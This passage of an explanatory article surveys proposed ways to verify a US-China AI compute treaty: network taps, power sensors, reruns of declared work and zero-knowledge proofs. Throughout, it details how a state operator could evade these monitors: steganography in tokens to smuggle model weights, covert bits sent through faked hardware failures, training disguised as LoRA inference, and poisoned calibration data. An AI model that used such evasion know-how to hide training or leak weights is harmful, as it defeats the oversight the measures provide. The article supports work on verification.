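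Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap at the edge of the data center instead. It would work as follows:

1. Every cable between the AI cluster and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites spare fields in the data packets with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't hide messages in the fields or in the timing.
3. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
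4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and reports whether the results agree.

The two governments don't have to trust any single processor. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, because a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

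The verifier doesn't need to check every record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200).

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. Chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly, and the verifier has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would add up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

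Exact reruns would close this gap. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, Naci Cankaya has shown that an auditor who knows the details of an operator's setup can reproduce a model's answers exactly, even on different hardware. The operator would have to record those details and share them with the secure facility.

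A tap at the edge would make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. Small results could still get out. By faking hardware failures at the normal rate, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could send about 1,200 bits a day, or 150 characters of text, which could be enough to answer an important question. The design also assumes that data has no other way out, such as a radio, a signal in the power line or a technician with a drive, so people would still have to guard the building.

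Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled 39 million bits a second, far below the 100 billion that one ordinary data center link carries. Other engineers have built similar filters that run at the higher speed. Cankaya's group expects a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. A related proposal, *If you can't trust then verify*, is also at an early stage.

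Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method that reveals even less. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips and limit the speed of the connections between groups. The connections would be fast enough for a model to answer users in text but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. The method needs only slight changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. It would suit data centers whose operators have promised not to do large-scale training, but not those where such training is permitted.

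### Power sensors and rerunning declared work

The third design starts with a sensor around a server's power cable. Training updates the model repeatedly, and each update causes a recognizable change in the current. Inference, the use of a finished model, does not involve these updates.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the electric current to one Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

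They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Software that had learned from three of the disguises caught at least 99 percent of cases of the fourth, except when the fourth was diluted low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In this method, the operator adjusts only a small set of parameters and hides the brief updates among ordinary inference. The software caught 48 to 88 percent of these cases, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for detecting the dip in current during each update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and LoRA is better suited to modifying an existing model than to building a new one.

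Chips have power and memory counters, which are cheaper to use. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that uses these readings and was about 98 percent accurate, though it caught only 43 percent of the hardest disguised cases. But the operator's software reports the readings, so a cheating operator could replay those from a legal job.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so the verifier doesn't have to predict every disguise. During a test day on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

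That false alarm rate would be too high for a large site. If each of 10,000 chips had its own sensor and the same rate, an honest operator would trigger about 1,100 alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The model in the test had only 168 million parameters, and nobody has yet tried one sensor on several chips.

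The software learns from recordings of permitted work. If the operator leaves out a type of work by mistake, the alarm usually sounds almost constantly and everyone notices. The most worrying result is that an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can teach the software to ignore training. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration recordings made the system miss one kind of hidden training completely. The system raised no extra alarms and still caught ordinary training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings and test the system with work that closely resembles what the operator might hide.

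An alarm also doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson's system was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

Sensors can also help verifiers account for a site's total computation. The operator declares all its jobs, and the verifier reruns a sample to confirm them, then uses power readings to check whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. If 5 percent of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s remains unexplained, it could add up to a run of 10²⁴ operations in about two months. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would take six days, so the largest sites need the most exact accounting. Kimpson and two colleagues found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that rerunning the declared work sharply tightens the limit on how much computation an operator could hide. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026),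 they detected hidden training from the power readings of a whole data center, but only in a simulation.

To make a training run checkable, the operator saves the model's parameters at intervals and records which data came next. The verifier starts from one saved version, repeats the segment of training that followed, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. If a run of 10²⁵ operations has 1,000 segments and a tenth are false, repeating 30 at random has a 96 percent chance of exposing the fraud. This would take a secure cluster of 1,000 H100s about nine days.

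Both governments would have to trust that cluster with American and Chinese models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Training is also harder to check than inference. A discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* on the forum LessWrong recommends checking inference first and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This is a problem for the reference agreement, which exists to give warning of large training runs before they finish.

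### The engineers building prototypes

Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (*Time*, August 2026) describes the small group of engineers working on such technology. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in this field, hosted the H200 that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning on a rack of H200s. The post also mentions that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

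The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so the tests could be more informative than another demonstration by the equipment's inventors, who may not think of the attacks a government would use.

Studies so far show that the basic measurements work on a single chip, but not that the three designs would work in a data center owned by a hostile state. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the technical demonstrations as still at an early stage, for lack of engineers and money. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for the devices until they mature.

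### How harmless reports add up

Even a device that works perfectly may reveal more than its designers intended. Collateral inference is the use of compliance data to learn secrets unrelated to compliance. Suppose a laboratory with 50,000 H100s reports to the treaty secretariat each week only that no undeclared run took place and what share of its chips worked on declared training. A rival's analysts could combine these reports with other information to infer such secrets.

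| Weeks | Chips in training | Other information | What the analysts infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 90% | Steady power use | A large training run is under way |
| 13–17 | 15% | Job advertisements for model testers | Engineers are testing the finished model |
| 18 | 15% | The company releases a model | Release comes six weeks after training ends |
| 19–24 | 15% | New chillers in satellite images | The laboratory is expanding |
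| 25 | 90% | Power use rises and stays high | The next release is due around week 42 |

The analysts can work out a schedule by combining the reports, even though no single report contains one. They can also estimate the first run at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A competitor could time its release to come first, and a government could plan around the date when its rival expected a new capability.

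Daley adds that records of chip availability and outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Governments also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from stored data, so a report that is safe to share today may not be safe later.

The laboratory's government could ask to report monthly, which would make the dates less precise. But 50,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in six days, so a monthly report might arrive long after an illegal run had finished.

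### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that such conflicts are self-reinforcing. A government that fears collateral inference provides less data, so its rival becomes less sure that the government is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better AI analysis can find violations in less data, which should allow a treaty to require less. But it can also find more secrets in the same data, and the inspected government will assume the worst because it can't see how good its rival's software is. Daley concludes that a monitor with better technology can narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept.

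This is plausible, but not every improvement need have that effect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the range of acceptable monitoring shrinks only if exposure grows faster than detection, and Daley measures neither. The power sensors offer some evidence that the two can grow at different rates. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters, or the text users had typed. But their own classifier worked almost as well after they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256. A treaty could therefore require a slow sensor that physically could not record the finest detail. Researchers would still have to test how much the slower signal reveals.

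Such a sensor would need a property that Daley calls filterability. A monitoring channel is filterable if information about compliance can be separated from other secrets, and if the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The glass splitter in the network tap meets part of this standard, because the operator sees exactly what the verifier receives. But the number of hashes might reveal how busy the site is, unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

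To establish filterability, Daley wants the treaty's technical body to specify which attackers it guards against and what each device reveals beyond compliance. Testers would then ask the same questions repeatedly and combine the answers with other data, as the analysts in the example did. The body would also limit how long it keeps information.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure in which researchers measured the leakage in six narrow verification tasks and reduced it by design. But Daley warns that success in these tasks does not establish filterability for a whole treaty system facing a hostile state. Daley also warns that no safeguard on a treaty's devices can limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Some leakage is unavoidable, so the two governments would have to agree on how much to accept.

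### What a zero-knowledge proof can promise

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nuclear scientists have found a way to do this with physical objects. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that American and Soviet treaties mostly dealt with missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Inspectors could confirm that a warhead is real by comparing it with one known to be genuine, but an ordinary image of either would reveal the design.

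In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution:

1. The host privately works out how many neutrons would pass through the genuine warhead and reach each detector in a grid behind it.
2. It loads each detector in advance with the number needed to reach a fixed total. If the total is 5,000 and 3,800 neutrons would arrive, the detector starts at 1,200.
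3. The host prepares two such grids. The inspectors decide at random which goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the one they are testing.
4. Neutrons pass through both. If the warheads match, every detector reads about 5,000, which reveals nothing about the design. If the second is a fake, some readings differ.

Without the random choice, a host could load one grid to suit a fake warhead. With it, a host that tries this has at least a 50 percent chance of being caught each time, and five rounds raise that to 97 percent. Glaser, Goldston and others later tested the method with metal cubes in place of warheads.

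The method can't show that the first warhead is genuine. If both are fakes, they will match perfectly. Kimpson compares this to the recordings of permitted work, which are useless if the operator has tampered with them. The warhead's design is also protected only if the host is honest, since readings from a warhead that doesn't match may reveal part of its design.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular AI model produced a given answer without revealing the model. Such proofs have taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the work they check. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed this gap in the past two years, and that proofs fast enough for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. In an update to his plan for taps and reruns, Cankaya wrote that he had underestimated how soon the proofs might be practical. They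 could remove the need for a heavily guarded facility where the verifier reruns the work.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial AI services, is unusually clear about what it would still reveal, which includes the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers, the dates of model updates and a public log of outages. Customers can already see most of this, but the analysts in the earlier example would want the update dates and outages in particular.

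*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results that limit how quickly anyone can verify a computation that draws on an outside source of information. A more basic problem for a treaty is that a proof covers only the work the operator chooses to prove. It can show that a declared run followed the rules, but not that the same chips did no undeclared work or that there is no second data center.

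### The people who remain

Someone still has to install the taps and sensors, check that each device matches its agreed design, and guard against data leaving the building by other routes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on physical monitoring of both the taps and the facility that reruns the work. Inspectors would also have to be present when the operator records its permitted work, since 90 seconds of cheating can spoil the result.

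Repairs would bring inspectors back regularly. Based on a training run by Meta, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. A site with 10,000 chips would therefore have about five failures a day. To replace a chip, a technician may have to open a sealed server or disconnect a sensor.

People also have to judge the results. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger challenge inspections, so that no government has to accuse another. This would help when a violator has powerful allies, but with today's false alarm rates it would constantly send inspectors to compliant sites unless someone sorted the alarms first. The IAEA already sorts public information this way. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the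 agency's software collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day and ranks them by relevance, then analysts confirm or discard each item by hand.

The analysts can work in another country, out of the host's reach, but the technicians have to work on site, and the host would know their names and faces. A government that wanted to disable a sensor might find it easier to bribe or threaten the person who maintains it than to defeat the technology. Technicians should therefore work in pairs, one from each side, so that nobody opens a monitored server alone.
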